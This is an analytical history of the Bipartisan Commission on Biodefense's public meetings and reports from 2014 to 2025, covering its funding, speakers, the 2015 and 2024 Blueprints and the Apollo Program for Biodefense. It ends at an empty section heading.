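# The Public Meetings of the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense

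## How the Commission's public meetings began, 2014–2018

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense is a private group of former senior US officials that studies how well the United States can defend itself against biological attacks, laboratory accidents and natural outbreaks of disease. The term "biodefense" covers every stage of that defense, from prevention and detection to response and recovery. The group started in 2014 as the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense and took its present name in September 2019. It gathers information through reading, private interviews and public meetings. At the public meetings, commissioners listen for several hours, often a full day, as officials, scientists and company executives speak and take questions. Only some of the meetings are followed by reports.

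The same six people served as members from 2014 to 2018. The co-chairs were Joe Lieberman, a former senator from Connecticut, and Tom Ridge, a former governor of Pennsylvania and Secretary of Homeland Security. The other four were Tom Daschle, a former Senate majority leader; Donna Shalala, a former Secretary of Health and Human Services; Ken Wainstein, a homeland security adviser to President George W. Bush; and Jim Greenwood, a former congressman who ran the Biotechnology Industry Organization, a trade group. Seven specialists attended as "ex officio" members, and a small staff drafted the reports.

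In the preface to their first report, *A National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2015), the members of the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense wrote that they "provided this charge to ourselves", without a commission from Congress or the President. The Panel therefore had no power to summon witnesses or make agencies answer, but it did have good connections. In December 2015, seven weeks after the report came out, the co-chairs and the two leading members of the Senate homeland security committee went through it with Vice President Joe Biden at the White House, according to the event list of the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense.

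### Who paid, and how a meeting runs

The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, and the Inter-University Center for Terrorism Studies initially hosted the Panel. Hudson was also its fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives money for a group with no legal entity of its own. Open Philanthropy, a funder, lists an expected budget of about $570,000 for the first four meetings and the report on its grant page. The budget included $104,000 for public relations firms, $102,500 for staff, and $196,000 for honoraria, the largest item, at roughly $8,000 to $10,000 per person per event. Open Philanthropy does not name the recipients of the honoraria, but they were probably the Panel's six members, since paying each of them $8,000 for four meetings would total $192,000.

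All of the Panel's early funding came from the biodefense industry. By early February 2015, after two meetings, the Panel had raised about $125,000 and had postponed its third meeting because it lacked money. Good Ventures, the foundation that worked with Open Philanthropy, then gave $300,000, a little over half the budget. A later Open Philanthropy page lists a second grant of $1.3 million to fund the work through 2017, increased to $1.8 million in February 2017.

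The industry money is relevant to reading the reports because companies that make vaccines and drugs against anthrax or smallpox sell mainly to the federal government and gain if it buys more. Greenwood argued in the Washington Examiner's *America not ready for a bioterror attack* that such companies needed stronger incentives, and the Panel later recommended them. The recommendation may well have been right, and plenty of people outside the industry held the same view, but the Panel was not disinterested.

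The format has changed little. One or more commissioners open the day, and speakers present in panels of three or four and then take questions from the commissioners. A keynote speaker usually talks during lunch. Other people from the field attend as observers, and Open Philanthropy noted that the meetings therefore also helped bring the biodefense community together. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2025) publishes recordings as a podcast, beginning with the second meeting, in January 2015. The recordings are an uneven record, with nearly seven hours of audio for April 2015 but an hour and a half for March 2015.

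### The four founding meetings

The Panel based the plan for its first meetings on Homeland Security Presidential Directive 10, the Bush administration's 2004 biodefense policy. The directive divides biodefense into four "pillars", and each meeting dealt with one of them.

The Commission held its first public meeting, on threat awareness, on 4 December 2014. The Hudson Institute (2014) announced testimony from congressional leaders, former executive branch officials, defense industry figures and a co-chair of the WMD Commission, an earlier inquiry into weapons of mass destruction. It also said the Commission's study would be finished by spring 2015, but it took longer.

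The second meeting, on 14 January 2015, covered prevention and protection. Its panels discussed arms control, quarantine, the vaccination of first responders, and the Select Agent Program, which sets federal rules on who may hold dangerous pathogens and toxins. The last panel considered lessons from Ebola and pandemic influenza. The next meeting, on 12 March, covered surveillance and detection. Its opening panel included Julie Gerberding, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who had moved to the drug company Merck. Later speakers discussed air sampling, clinical diagnosis, and how to identify who is behind an attack.

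The meeting on response and recovery, held on 1 April 2015, best shows who the Panel heard from. The Commission's published agenda lists 19 speakers. Five held government jobs at the time, including Oklahoma City's fire chief, a deputy commissioner of Chicago's health department and a US Postal Service manager responsible for delivering medicines in an emergency. Three came from universities. Nine worked for companies or consultancies, including the chief executives of the vaccine firms EpiVax and Emergent BioSolutions, and three of these nine had previously held government posts. The other two were a former congressman at Hudson and a retired White House biodefense adviser.

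The Panel took some of its evidence from people connected to it, as is common in a small field. Robert Kadlec, who spoke in April on leadership, had been the Panel's founding staff director until he left for a job with the Senate intelligence committee. Three of the March speakers (William Karesh, Yonah Alexander and Gerald Parker) are listed in the October report as ex officio members.

Four outside groups held roundtables to feed into the process:

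- The Alliance for Biosecurity, an industry coalition, spent a day in February 2015 on the development of medical countermeasures, meaning the vaccines, drugs, diagnostics and protective equipment used against a biological threat.
- Texas A&M's health science center convened a half-day on diseases that pass between animals and people.
- The MESH Coalition, based in Indiana, discussed how to pay for hospital preparedness.
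- New York City's health department compared notes with Washington, Los Angeles and Chicago on funding, on handing out medicines and on what to do after a positive result from BioWatch, the federal network of air samplers.

Representatives of all four reported back at the March meeting.

### From the meetings to the 2015 Blueprint

The Panel released the Blueprint on 28 October 2015. Asha George, the Commission's executive director, told Congress in George (2023) that it contained 33 recommendations broken into 87 action items. The members had set out to cover chemical threats as well, which the April agenda still mentioned, but they dropped the subject because they thought the biological danger was more pressing.

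The Blueprint mainly criticized the lack of a single leader for biodefense in the United States, which also had no comprehensive strategy or unified budget. It proposed putting the Vice President in charge, with authority over budgets and a coordination council at the White House. While the report was still in draft, Margaret Kosal, a bioterrorism specialist at Georgia Tech, had warned in the Washington Examiner that putting every resource into one agency would leave the country less prepared, because a central body would plan for a generic incident and lose the specialist detail. That objection mostly does not apply to the Blueprint, which would leave the programs in their departments and put a coordinator above them. It is unclear whether a Vice President would have time for the job.

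The Commission explicitly links the report as a whole to its public meetings. The preface lists the meetings first among the Panel's methods, ahead of interviews and research, and the summary describes the report's contents as the problems that people brought to the Panel's attention as the most serious. This is a stated link, whereas an inferred link rests only on a shared subject and plausible dates. It is easy to draw too many inferred links.

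The links between individual recommendations and the meetings are mostly inferred. Recommendation 31, for example, called for a modern system to detect airborne pathogens and gave the Department of Homeland Security five years to replace its existing BioWatch detectors or take them out of service. The March meeting had devoted a panel to the same problem, with Jeffrey Runge, a former chief medical officer of the department, among the speakers, and the New York roundtable had also discussed BioWatch. Both came before the recommendation, but an agenda shows only who spoke on a topic, not what they asked for. The recommendation could as easily have come from the staff's reading.

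### One problem at a time, 2017–2018

After a progress report in December 2016, the Panel began to hold meetings that each addressed a single problem from the Blueprint. Some of these carried the label "special focus", which the Commission applied loosely. Its event list includes the label for the meetings on attribution and economic costs, neither of which led to its own report. The label is missing from the event pages for agriculture and budgeting, although both subjects became "special focus" reports.

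The Panel took up agriculture first, at a meeting on 26 January 2017 at Kansas State University in Manhattan, Kansas. It wanted to know whether the country had the right priorities for protecting livestock from disease and whether its spending matched the danger. Speakers included a Kansas congressman, the state's agriculture secretary and an executive from the animal-health company Merial. According to a trade-press summary carried in the AASV's *Better Federal Coordination Needed to Protect Nation's Food Supply from Biological Attacks* (2017), one theme was that the Department of Agriculture needed to work more closely with the Department of Homeland Security.

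The report, published on 18 October 2017, is explicit about its link to the meeting. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Defense of Animal Agriculture* (2017) thanks the university for hosting, reprints the agenda and explains the method. Staff used a literature review to choose the meeting's topics. Afterwards they summarized the speakers' proposals and weighed them alongside interviews and further research. Kansas State University (2017) went further, describing the report as "based on" the January discussions.

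Unusually, the report cites a speaker's remarks close to a recommendation. Its references list the lunch talk by Bret Marsh, Indiana's state veterinarian, twice, the second time between works on disease surveillance in feral pigs and in wild birds. The report recommends more support for this kind of surveillance through the Department of Agriculture's National Wildlife Disease Program. The citation does not prove that the idea was Marsh's, but it is better evidence than an agenda that matches the recommendation.

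The Panel wanted law enforcement and animal-health officials to jointly investigate every outbreak of foreign animal disease in the country, because the FBI treats any such disease found there as suspicious. It also wanted a bank of antigens, the active ingredient of a vaccine, for foot-and-mouth disease. The existing North American bank held too little for a major outbreak. Making the vaccine from scratch can take 14 weeks, but manufacturers can turn stored antigen into 2.5 million doses within 21 days.

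The report also urged the federal government to fund research at the National Bio- and Agrodefense Facility, a laboratory costing about $1 billion that was under construction in Manhattan, Kansas. The host town stood to gain, but the Panel had a fair argument, because the administration's 2018 budget had just proposed eliminating another new federal biodefense laboratory and ending the Department of Homeland Security's research on animal disease. That December, Lieberman and the university's president, Richard Myers, testified at the Senate Committee on Agriculture, Nutrition, and Forestry's hearing *Safeguarding American Agriculture in a Globalized World* (2017).

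On 1 May 2017, the Panel met at Hudson to examine how leadership and coordination between agencies affected government spending on biodefense. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018), released on 26 February 2018, names the meeting in its acknowledgments and thanks Hudson for hosting "the Commission's public meeting on this topic". The report builds on Recommendation 4 of the Blueprint, which called for a unified budget.

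The Panel found biodefense work in 15 departments, eight independent agencies and the Smithsonian Institution. Each negotiated its own budget request with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that assembles the President's budget, and nobody combined the requests for Congress. When outbreaks came, Congress passed emergency funding bills, providing $5.4 billion for Ebola in 2014 and, after a seven-month delay, $1.1 billion for Zika in 2016. The Panel asked for one integrated request with a five-year plan, and for a standing emergency fund of at least $2 billion. Congress later passed a law requiring OMB to analyze biodefense spending each year. The Panel welcomed the law, and a trade-press item relayed by KFF, a health policy organization, described it as incorporating the Panel's recommendation.

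The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's public meeting on 17 January 2018 examined whether state, local, tribal and territorial governments could cope with a large biological event, given that they would be the first to face one. *Holding the Line on Biodefense*, a report on the needs of the same governments and of responders and health workers, comes right after the budget report in the Commission's publications list. Its entry mentions no meeting, so its link to the January meeting is inferred from the close match of subject.

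The other three meetings have no separate report in that list. One of them, on attribution, was held at the Hoover Institution's Washington office on 3 October 2017. Attribution means establishing which pathogen someone used, where it came from and who was responsible, to a standard that would support a prosecution or a military response. Recommendation 9 of the Blueprint had called for a national system for making such decisions. The agenda, the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense's *Biological Attribution* (2017), includes the question of what information it would take to bring in the National Security Council after an attack. Two of the speakers, Edward You of the FBI and Randall Murch of Virginia Tech, had addressed the subject in March 2015.

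Only half of the day was public. The open session ended with a lunch talk by the geneticist Paul Keim on the anthrax letters of 2001. The panels on evidence and decision-making that followed, where an FBI laboratory chief and a State Department official spoke, were closed. In the headline of a press release dated the same day, the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense (2017) called the United States "not prepared" to identify the perpetrators of biological attacks. The Panel had evidently reached that view before it heard the day's evidence. This was reasonable after two years of work on the question, but it suggests that some meetings served to publicize the Panel's positions as much as to form them.

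On 25 April 2018 the Panel discussed biological threats that cross borders and whether global health security should be a higher national and international priority. On 31 July it discussed how a large biological event would affect business, finance and the economy, and what private companies should do before, during and after one.

### The National Biodefense Strategy and the November 2018 meeting

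Recommendation 3 of the Blueprint was to create a single national strategy, and Congress required one in the defense authorization act for 2017. The Panel met on 2 November 2017 to discuss how to carry out the strategy, which the administration was still drafting. An advisory from the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense (2017) listed Tim Ziemer, a retired rear admiral, and Andrea Hall to give the White House's perspective.

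The White House released the National Biodefense Strategy on 18 September 2018. It covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks together, as the Panel had wanted. The Panel had called for such a document before Congress required it, so the Panel may have had some influence, though earlier commissions had also pressed the government on biological threats.

Eight weeks later, on 14 November, White House representatives came to Hudson to discuss the Strategy with the Panel. The Panel spent the rest of the meeting checking progress on the 2015 Blueprint. According to the Hudson Institute's *Biodefense Indicators* (2018), it reviewed a sample of the action items it thought the government could have finished in three years. This was a narrower test than the progress report of December 2016, which had covered every recommendation, and it was weighted toward the easier items.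 The Panel had still been pressing the Blueprint's first recommendation, to put the Vice President in charge, in its budget report that February.

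## Meetings on new technology and COVID-19, 2019–2021

The Panel first met in 2019 on 5 February, to discuss the parts of biodefense that are the responsibility of the Department of Defense alone. It next met on 11 July in New York City to discuss "A Manhattan Project for Biodefense", a very large national research and development effort that the government and private companies would share. By then, Lisa Monaco, a former White House homeland security adviser, had joined the Panel, and Donna Shalala had left.

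### A Manhattan Project for biodefense

In the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's press release *Panel to Discuss ‘A Manhattan Project for Biodefense’ at NYC Public Meeting* (2019), Lieberman recalled the wartime project that built the atomic bomb and called for a similar effort against infectious disease and bioterrorism. The Panel invited people from the kinds of organizations that had worked on the original project. According to the Commission's event page, *A Manhattan Project for Biodefense* (2019), these organizations included the military, federal agencies, universities, industry and the predecessors of today's national laboratories. Speakers discussed the biological threat, current research, the resources it needed and the risk to business. They also discussed a universal flu vaccine, which would protect against many strains at once, as an example of work that agencies and companies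 could do together.

The featured speaker, Max Brooks, discussed the history of biological warfare. Brooks wrote the zombie novel *World War Z* and was a fellow at West Point's Modern War Institute. He and the Panel had just produced a graphic novel on the same subject as his talk. Getting attention was probably part of the purpose, and a novelist was a sensible choice for that.

At this stage the proposal was mostly an analogy. The Panel announced no budget, deadline or list of technologies, although speakers may have suggested some during more than six hours of discussion.

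### COVID-19 moves the meetings online

The Commission, as it was called from that September, held two more in-person meetings before the pandemic. One was on cyberbiosecurity. The other, held at Colorado State University on 5 November 2019, returned to the defense of agriculture.

On 10 February 2020 the Commission and Hudson hosted a two-hour panel discussion on the new coronavirus. The Commission's first full meeting on the subject was a virtual one, "COVID-19: Forewarned, But Not Forearmed", released on 8 May. In its event list, the Commission called the pandemic "a real-time stress test" of the country's preparedness. Speakers described the federal and non-federal responses, the problems they had faced and the solutions they wanted. The Commission also asked whether the country could handle the disease if it spread widely, and what the response so far meant for the next outbreak.

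The second COVID-19 meeting, on 21 July, dealt mainly with states and localities. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *COVID Complexities* (2020) lists four speakers:

- Jason Crow, a Colorado congressman on the House Armed Services Committee
- Jared Moskowitz, Florida's emergency management director
- David Mitchell, president of an international association of ambulance service chiefs
- Alexis Madrigal, a writer at *The Atlantic* and co-founder of the COVID Tracking Project, which compiled figures from the states

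The talks covered hospital preparedness, emergency management, disease tracking and the danger of a second crisis during the first. The Commission turned to a journalist, Madrigal, for evidence on tracking the disease. Six months later it called for a national public health data system, though it did not connect that proposal to Madrigal's talk.

The online meetings were shorter and less open than the earlier ones. The Commission's recordings of the three meetings in the second half of 2019 each last between five and six and a half hours. The May 2020 recording lasts two hours and 18 minutes, and the next two last just under four hours each. The Commission recorded the July and September sessions a week before it showed them, and it told journalists that they could not ask questions at the end of the September one. Going online did little to widen access, since the Panel had already offered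 a live stream from New York in 2019.

### From the September 2020 meeting to the Apollo Program

At the September session, "The Biological Event Horizon: No Return or Total Resilience", the Commission returned to the subject of the New York meeting. In the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Focus of Next Commission Meeting* (2020), Ridge complained that the country was too often "fighting the last war" and argued that stockpiling ventilators and new vaccines would not be enough. He warned that advances in biotechnology, and wider access to it, were raising the risk of man-made outbreaks.

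The agenda, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *The Biological Event Horizon* (2020), covers the same two themes. Representatives Susan Brooks, a Republican from Indiana, and Diana DeGette, a Democrat from Colorado, opened with the role of Congress. Three speakers then discussed emerging risks: Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit; Sohini Ramachandran, a computational biologist at Brown University; and Nita Madhav, chief executive of the epidemic-risk company Metabiota. The last panel, on using new technology in biodefense, included Kavita Berger of the National Academies of Sciences and Luciana Borio of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies.

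On 15 January 2021 the Commission published *The Apollo Program for Biodefense*. Its model was now the moon landing. President Kennedy had promised in 1961 to land a person on the moon before the decade was out, and the Commission set its own deadline at the end of the 2020s. It acknowledged that this project would need many separate advances, while both earlier projects had a single goal each.

The report only partly states its link to the meetings. In describing its methods, the Commission refers to "a formal meeting of the Commission" whose structure and topics came out of its preliminary research, but it does not name the meeting. This was most likely the September 2020 session. That month the Commission also held four private roundtables for the report, and Yassif, Madhav and Borio are all among the 66 experts it interviewed. The report does not mention the New York meeting, and it cites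 the Manhattan Project only as one of several big national efforts, alongside the interstate highways and GPS. The link between the 2019 meeting and the 2021 report is therefore an inference, though a strong one, because the same six members were asking for the same kind of program.

### What the Commission proposed

The Commission made four recommendations. It called for carrying out the 2015 Blueprint in full. It asked the White House to write a national science and technology strategy for biodefense, as an annex to the 2018 National Biodefense Strategy. It recommended that the program have its own budget, covering every agency involved, within a unified biodefense budget. Finally, it asked Congress to provide multiyear funding so that agencies and companies could plan beyond the immediate crisis. A dedicated deputy assistant to the President, on the National Security Council, would run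 the program.

The Commission estimated that the most ambitious version of the program would cost about $10 billion a year. In a 2021 article for HSToday, a homeland security news site, it specified ten years of spending at that level and compared this with the more than $16 trillion that it expected COVID-19 to cost the United States. Ten years of the program would cost about 0.6 percent of that sum, so it would pay for itself if it reduced the damage from one comparable pandemic by 1 percent.

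That is a good argument for spending the money, and it does not depend on the Commission's much bolder claim that the program would "effectively end the era of pandemic threats by 2030". The Commission gave little support for that claim. It did not divide the $10 billion among the technologies or estimate how much each would reduce the risk, and its staff used no quantitative methods. It also acknowledged that some of the technologies existed only as demonstrations or prototypes.

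The report has fifteen technology priorities. (The Commission added AI as a sixteenth in 2026.) The Commission did not group them, but they sort fairly easily by purpose:

| Purpose | Priorities |
|---|---|
| Vaccines and drugs | Vaccine candidates for prototype pathogens; drugs that each work against several pathogens; flexible and scalable manufacturing; needle-free delivery |
| Finding infections | Ubiquitous genetic sequencing; minimally invasive and non-invasive detection; tests for very many pathogens at once; rapid tests usable wherever a person is |
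| Data and forecasting | Digital pathogen surveillance; a national public health data system; a national pathogen surveillance and forecasting center |
| Physical protection | Better protective equipment; buildings that suppress the spread of pathogens |
| Preventing accidents and attacks | Laboratory biosafety; technologies to deter and prevent bad actors |

The Commission's vaccine priority was to have, before any outbreak, a vaccine for at least one "prototype" virus from each viral family that infects people. Scientists keep finding new species that infect people, but the number of families those species belong to has leveled off at 25, and work on a vaccine for one virus often carries over to its relatives. If a relative of a prototype emerged, developers could reuse the approach and the earlier trial data, and begin human trials quickly. The Commission accepted that researchers still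 had to establish how well results carry over from one virus to the next.

Most ordinary tests check for one specific pathogen, so someone has to suspect it first. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample and can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for, including an engineered one. In 2021 sequencers were still too expensive and too difficult to operate for routine use. The Commission wanted research into smaller machines, simpler sample preparation and lower running costs, with the aim of developing an affordable handheld device.

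Of the Commission's priorities, the one on buildings needs the least new science. Engineers design buildings to withstand fires and earthquakes but have paid little attention to disease. Filters, better-planned airflow and self-sterilizing surfaces would work all the time, even before anyone noticed an outbreak, without requiring people to change their behavior much. The Commission proposed pilot studies in high-risk places, then tax credits and grants, and eventually regulation.

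### Early mentions of AI

The Commission proposed two uses of AI in the Apollo report, both for defense. For digital surveillance, it suggested using machine learning to search medical bulletins, livestock reports and social media for signs of an outbreak. For deterrence, it wanted software that could tell engineered DNA from natural DNA and help trace who had made it. It noted that AI had gone from "AI winter", a period of low interest and funding, to "AI summer" since the anthrax attacks of 2001, but that few people had applied it to this problem. Developers would first need datasets to train such software. The Commission did not discuss whether AI might help an attacker.

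A member of the Commission's staff had very probably written about the risks of combining AI with biotechnology. In 2020 the journal *Health Security* published a paper on those risks by John T. O'Brien and Cassidy Nelson. The Apollo report lists John T. O'Brien as the Commission's research associate and thanks Cassidy Nelson for help with the research. He is also the "J.T. O'Brien" in the Commission's event list, a research associate who speaks on the Apollo Program at a symposium in June 2022. Because both names match, it is very unlikely that a different O'Brien wrote the paper, but the Commission does not confirm it, and the paper is not among the report's 79 references.

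The September 2020 agenda and the Commission's summaries of all its meetings from 2019 to 2021 do not mention AI. Speakers may still have brought it up, most likely at the two meetings on cyberbiosecurity, whose recordings run to more than ten hours.

### Cyberbiosecurity

Cyberbiosecurity means protecting biological data, laboratories and manufacturing from digital attack. An intruder might steal information about a dangerous pathogen or disrupt the systems that run a vaccine plant. The 2015 Blueprint had already recommended better protection for information about pathogens.

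The Commission met at Hudson on 17 September 2019 to discuss the overlap between cybersecurity and biodefense. According to its *Cyberbio Convergence* (2019), it did so because the government spent enormous sums on preventing cyberattacks and far less on countering biological ones, while the two fields were merging. Speakers from federal agencies, universities, industry and law enforcement discussed weaknesses in the data systems for pathogens and biological manufacturing.

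Chrissy Houlahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Pennsylvania, was a featured speaker. *Event Recap* (Ray, 2019) reports that she talked about the security of data on biological threats, China's future effect on the American bioeconomy (the part of the economy based on biology), and how to recruit and educate people for biosecurity work. Only the first topic is cyberbiosecurity in the strict sense. The Commission evidently used the term broadly, and one of its stated aims for the day was for the bioeconomy to grow "unimpeded".

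The Commission returned to the subject with a virtual meeting, "Biologia et Machina", recorded on 15 June 2021 and shown a week later. The event page, *Biologia et Machina* (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2021), describes the session as building on the 2019 meeting.

The best-known participant was Jason Matheny, then a White House deputy assistant for technology and national security. He had advised on the Apollo report while at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which does much of its work on AI. Charles Fracchia, a vice president at the laboratory-software company Dotmatics, also took part. Dotmatics publicized his appearance in *Cyberbiosecurity Threats Headlined US Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense Meeting* (2021). Companies like Dotmatics stand to gain if laboratories spend more on digital security.

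Neither meeting led to a report devoted to cyberbiosecurity. The closest is *Insidious Scourge* (October 2021), which covers biological risks to critical infrastructure and calls for sharing and securing information. Any link to the June meeting is inferred and weak.

### Saving Sisyphus and the Athena Agenda

The Commission held two of its 2021 meetings after publishing the related reports. One, a virtual meeting on 23 March about the needs of first responders, took its name and starting point from *Holding the Line on Biodefense*, the 2018 report on state and local governments. The other was about biodetection, the use of equipment to detect pathogens in the environment.

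*Saving Sisyphus: Advanced Biodetection for the 21st Century* came out on 13 October 2021, twenty years after letters containing anthrax reached the Capitol. It mainly criticized BioWatch, which the government had set up in 2003. The Commission said there was little evidence that BioWatch detected the pathogens it was meant to find, and that even a correct result would arrive too late for the government to respond effectively.

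The HSToday article blamed old equipment and the Department of Homeland Security's continued reliance on a needs assessment from 18 years earlier. The department also had trouble telling companies what it required, so they did not know what to build. The 2015 Blueprint's five-year deadline for the detectors had passed in October 2020.

The biodetection meeting followed on 2 November, in person, and lasted more than six hours. Speakers discussed problems with the federal programs, advances in detection technology and what a modern system should be able to do. The Commission explicitly linked the meeting to its report, giving both the same main title and presenting the "new report" in the meeting's description. The report had come out almost three weeks earlier, so nothing said at the meeting can have shaped it. The Commission used the meeting to argue for its recommendations and perhaps to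 work out the next steps.

The Commission proposed the Apollo Program for Biodefense before holding a public meeting on it. In September 2021 the Biden administration published the American Pandemic Preparedness Plan, which the Commission praised as a bold investment of the kind it had asked for. On 8 December the Commission met in Washington for "The Athena Agenda: Executing The Apollo Program for Biodefense". It wanted to know what federal agencies were already doing, what companies should contribute, and how agencies and companies could finish the program within ten years.

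The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense published *The Athena Agenda* on 12 April 2022. It contains recommendations for each of the fifteen priorities and names the government bodies that should lead and answer for the work. The 2021 report had left most of those assignments open. In its summary, the Commission wrote of ending pandemics "within a decade", which, if taken literally, moved the target from 2030 to 2032.

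The summary ties the report to the Apollo Program but does not mention the December meeting, so the link between the meeting and the report is inferred. The shared title and the four-month gap make the inference strong, and in this case the speakers could at least have influenced the report. Two of the commissioners listed in the report had earlier given the Commission evidence. Susan Brooks spoke in September 2020, while still in Congress, and the staff had interviewed Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the Food and Drug Administration, for the Apollo report.

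## Rewriting the Blueprint and moving to the Atlantic Council, 2022 to spring 2026

By the start of 2022, the Commission's main set of recommendations, the 2015 Blueprint, was more than six years old and predated COVID-19. Over the next two years the Commission held nine public meetings, revisited most of the Blueprint's subjects, and wrote a new Blueprint.

### Nine meetings on familiar subjects

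The meeting on 22 March 2022 covered the biological threat, including weapons, terrorism and arms races, and which federal agencies were responsible for dealing with it. In its announcement, *The Biological Threat Expanse* (2022), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wrote that the country's experience of COVID-19 "continues to validate our original findings". The Commission had reached that view before the meeting, much as the Panel had with attribution in 2017.

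On 3 May the Commission discussed the Department of Homeland Security's part in dealing with biological threats. The meeting on 22 September was about partnerships, mainly how the government could get companies, universities and nonprofits to help develop new medical countermeasures. The meeting on 8 December was about response and recovery.

The two meetings in spring 2023 were titled "Informing Blueprint 2.0". The 21 March meeting covered preparedness, disease surveillance and faster data collection, and the 9 May meeting covered prevention, deterrence and attribution. When announcing both, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense promised the new Blueprint "later this year". It did not publish it in 2023, and held three more meetings before it did.

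On 27 July the Commission discussed how intelligence agencies follow biological threats and what they tell states and cities. All eleven speakers the Commission listed for its September meeting held, or had held, jobs in Indiana, the home state of commissioner Susan Brooks. One topic was protecting large crowds, so the speakers included the medical director of the Indianapolis Motor Speedway and a security executive from the company behind the Pacers basketball team. Bret Marsh, the state veterinarian whose 2017 talk the Panel had cited, spoke again. The last meeting of the series took place on 5 December.

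The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense writes in the methods section of *The National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024) that it held "four specific meetings to inform this report". It numbers the two from spring 2023 as the third and fourth but does not identify the first two. These were most likely the March and December 2022 meetings, on the threat and on response, because the four together would then repeat the plan of the founding meetings almost exactly. Any link between the Blueprint and the other five meetings is inferred. The Blueprint's appendix on past meetings contains small errors. It gives the total since 2014 as 33 but lists 34, and it dates the May 2022 meeting to 22 March.

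### Smallpox countermeasures and a donor

At the December 2023 meeting, the Commission discussed Defense Department policy, biodefense leadership, the powers of the Department of Health and Human Services, and how the government decides which smallpox countermeasures to stockpile. Bavarian Nordic, one of the Commission's donors, makes a smallpox vaccine and therefore had a commercial interest in those decisions.

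The Commission mentions no donation in its announcement of the meeting or in its notes to the recording. In the Blueprint, it discloses that "academia, foundations, and industry" support it and thanks its donors without naming them. Its list of everyone who has spoken at a meeting since 2014 includes a Paul Chaplin, which is the name of Bavarian Nordic's chief executive, but the list does not include speakers' affiliations or the meetings at which they spoke.

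Five months later the Commission recommended that Congress require a regular review of the smallpox vaccines and drugs in the national stockpile. Officials would also have to consider possible uses against related viruses, which would tend to raise the amount they think the country needs. Such a review has a sound public reason, since mpox is one of those viruses and had recently reached the United States. The recommendation closely matches the subject of the meeting, but the Commission does not say that it came from the meeting.

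The December meeting, the last of the series, may also have influenced the recommendation that Congress write the mission and powers of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) into law. The published text of that recommendation still begins with an editor's instruction, "Change text to:", so somebody revised it late, though they could have had many reasons unrelated to the meeting.

### What changed in the 2024 Blueprint

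The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2024) released the new Blueprint on 7 May 2024 at the National Press Club in Washington. Joe Lieberman had died shortly before, and the event was also a tribute to him.

The new Blueprint has 36 recommendations and 185 action items. The Commission had more than doubled the number of actions since 2015 while adding only three recommendations. Much of the new material is legislative detail, with the name of the law that Congress should amend and the official who should then act. This makes the document more useful to congressional staff and harder for anyone else to read. The Commission accepted that the government could not do everything at once, and it highlighted six subjects in its summary:

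- leadership from the White House
- a regularly updated national strategy
- cleaner indoor air
- medical countermeasures
- the protection of critical infrastructure
- a replacement for BioWatch, which it now called "a waste of money"

The most important change was to the first item on the list. In 2015 the Panel had wanted the Vice President to run biodefense. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense says the Obama administration considered the idea but instead restored a biodefense office within the National Security Council. The Trump administration abolished that office, and the Biden administration brought it back in 2021. Congress then created a separate White House office for pandemics, and the two offices had to divide the work.

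The Commission now asked Congress to make the National Security Advisor the legal head of biodefense, with a deputy to do the daily work. This was a sensible retreat from its earlier proposal to put the Vice President in charge. The National Security Advisor is probably at least as busy, but the deputy would have time for the job, and putting the arrangement in law would make it harder for the next president to undo.

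The Commission was less willing to soften its position on pandemics. It repeated that the Apollo Program could end them within ten years, which now meant by 2034.

### AI in the Blueprint

The Commission's 2021 Apollo report discussed AI only as a tool for defense. In 2024, the Commission devoted its tenth recommendation to the dangers of AI. It argued that AI reduces the hands-on knowledge that biological work requires and could help someone choose mutations that make a pathogen cause more severe disease. It also worried that AI combined with "cloud labs", which run experiments for remote customers on automated equipment, might let an attacker make and test a pathogen without laboratory skills.

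The Commission went further and wrote that people could already use openly available AI, including large language models, to help develop biological weapons. Its example was a drug-discovery model that generated candidate chemical weapons after researchers changed one of its settings. That result is disturbing, but it is poor evidence about language models and pathogens because it involved a specialized model and chemicals.

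All three action items under the recommendation would go to an existing federal committee on AI. The committee would identify the risks, write a framework for assessing them and produce a strategy for reducing them, including ways to restrict the use of dangerous biological research in language models.

It was more concrete about DNA synthesis screening, the checks meant to stop companies that make DNA to order from supplying dangerous sequences. Anyone with a federal grant for work involving synthetic DNA would have to buy it from a company that screens its orders and customers. That rule would help against attackers with or without AI, but it would not cover buyers without federal money.

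The Commission's descriptions of the nine meetings do not mention AI. Speakers may have raised it, but the recommendation more likely came from the staff's reading and interviews.

### What the Commission takes credit for

In its notes on the release event, the Commission lists three government actions among the 2015 Blueprint recommendations that were "taken up": the National Biodefense Strategy, the Defense Department's Biodefense Posture Review and the budget "crosscut". Congress had required the crosscut, a yearly analysis of biodefense spending.

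The government's own description partly supports the claim about the strategy. ASPR's *National Biodefense Strategy Goals*, a page from the federal health department's preparedness agency, describes the 2022 strategy and an accompanying presidential memorandum as "a single coordinated effort" across the government. That matches the Panel's recommendation, but it does not show that the government acted because of the Panel.

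The crosscut is a more limited success, even by the Commission's account. Congress passed the law in 2020, and the Office of Management and Budget delivered the first crosscut in January 2023. It showed about $12 billion in spending across 16 departments and agencies in fiscal year 2022. The Commission complained in the 2024 Blueprint that the budget office had not broken the total down by agency or compared it with the duties that the national strategy assigns. The Commission was also still asking for a posture review every four years.

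By September 2025, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2025) had added to the list the American Pandemic Preparedness Plan of 2021, along with executive orders and memoranda that it did not name. It also wrote that the White House had taken up recommendations from *The Athena Agenda* in America's Artificial Intelligence Action Plan, without saying which ones. AI was not among the fifteen priorities of *The Athena Agenda*, so the Commission was probably thinking of DNA synthesis screening, which many other groups also wanted.

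### A wider range of subjects, 2024–2025

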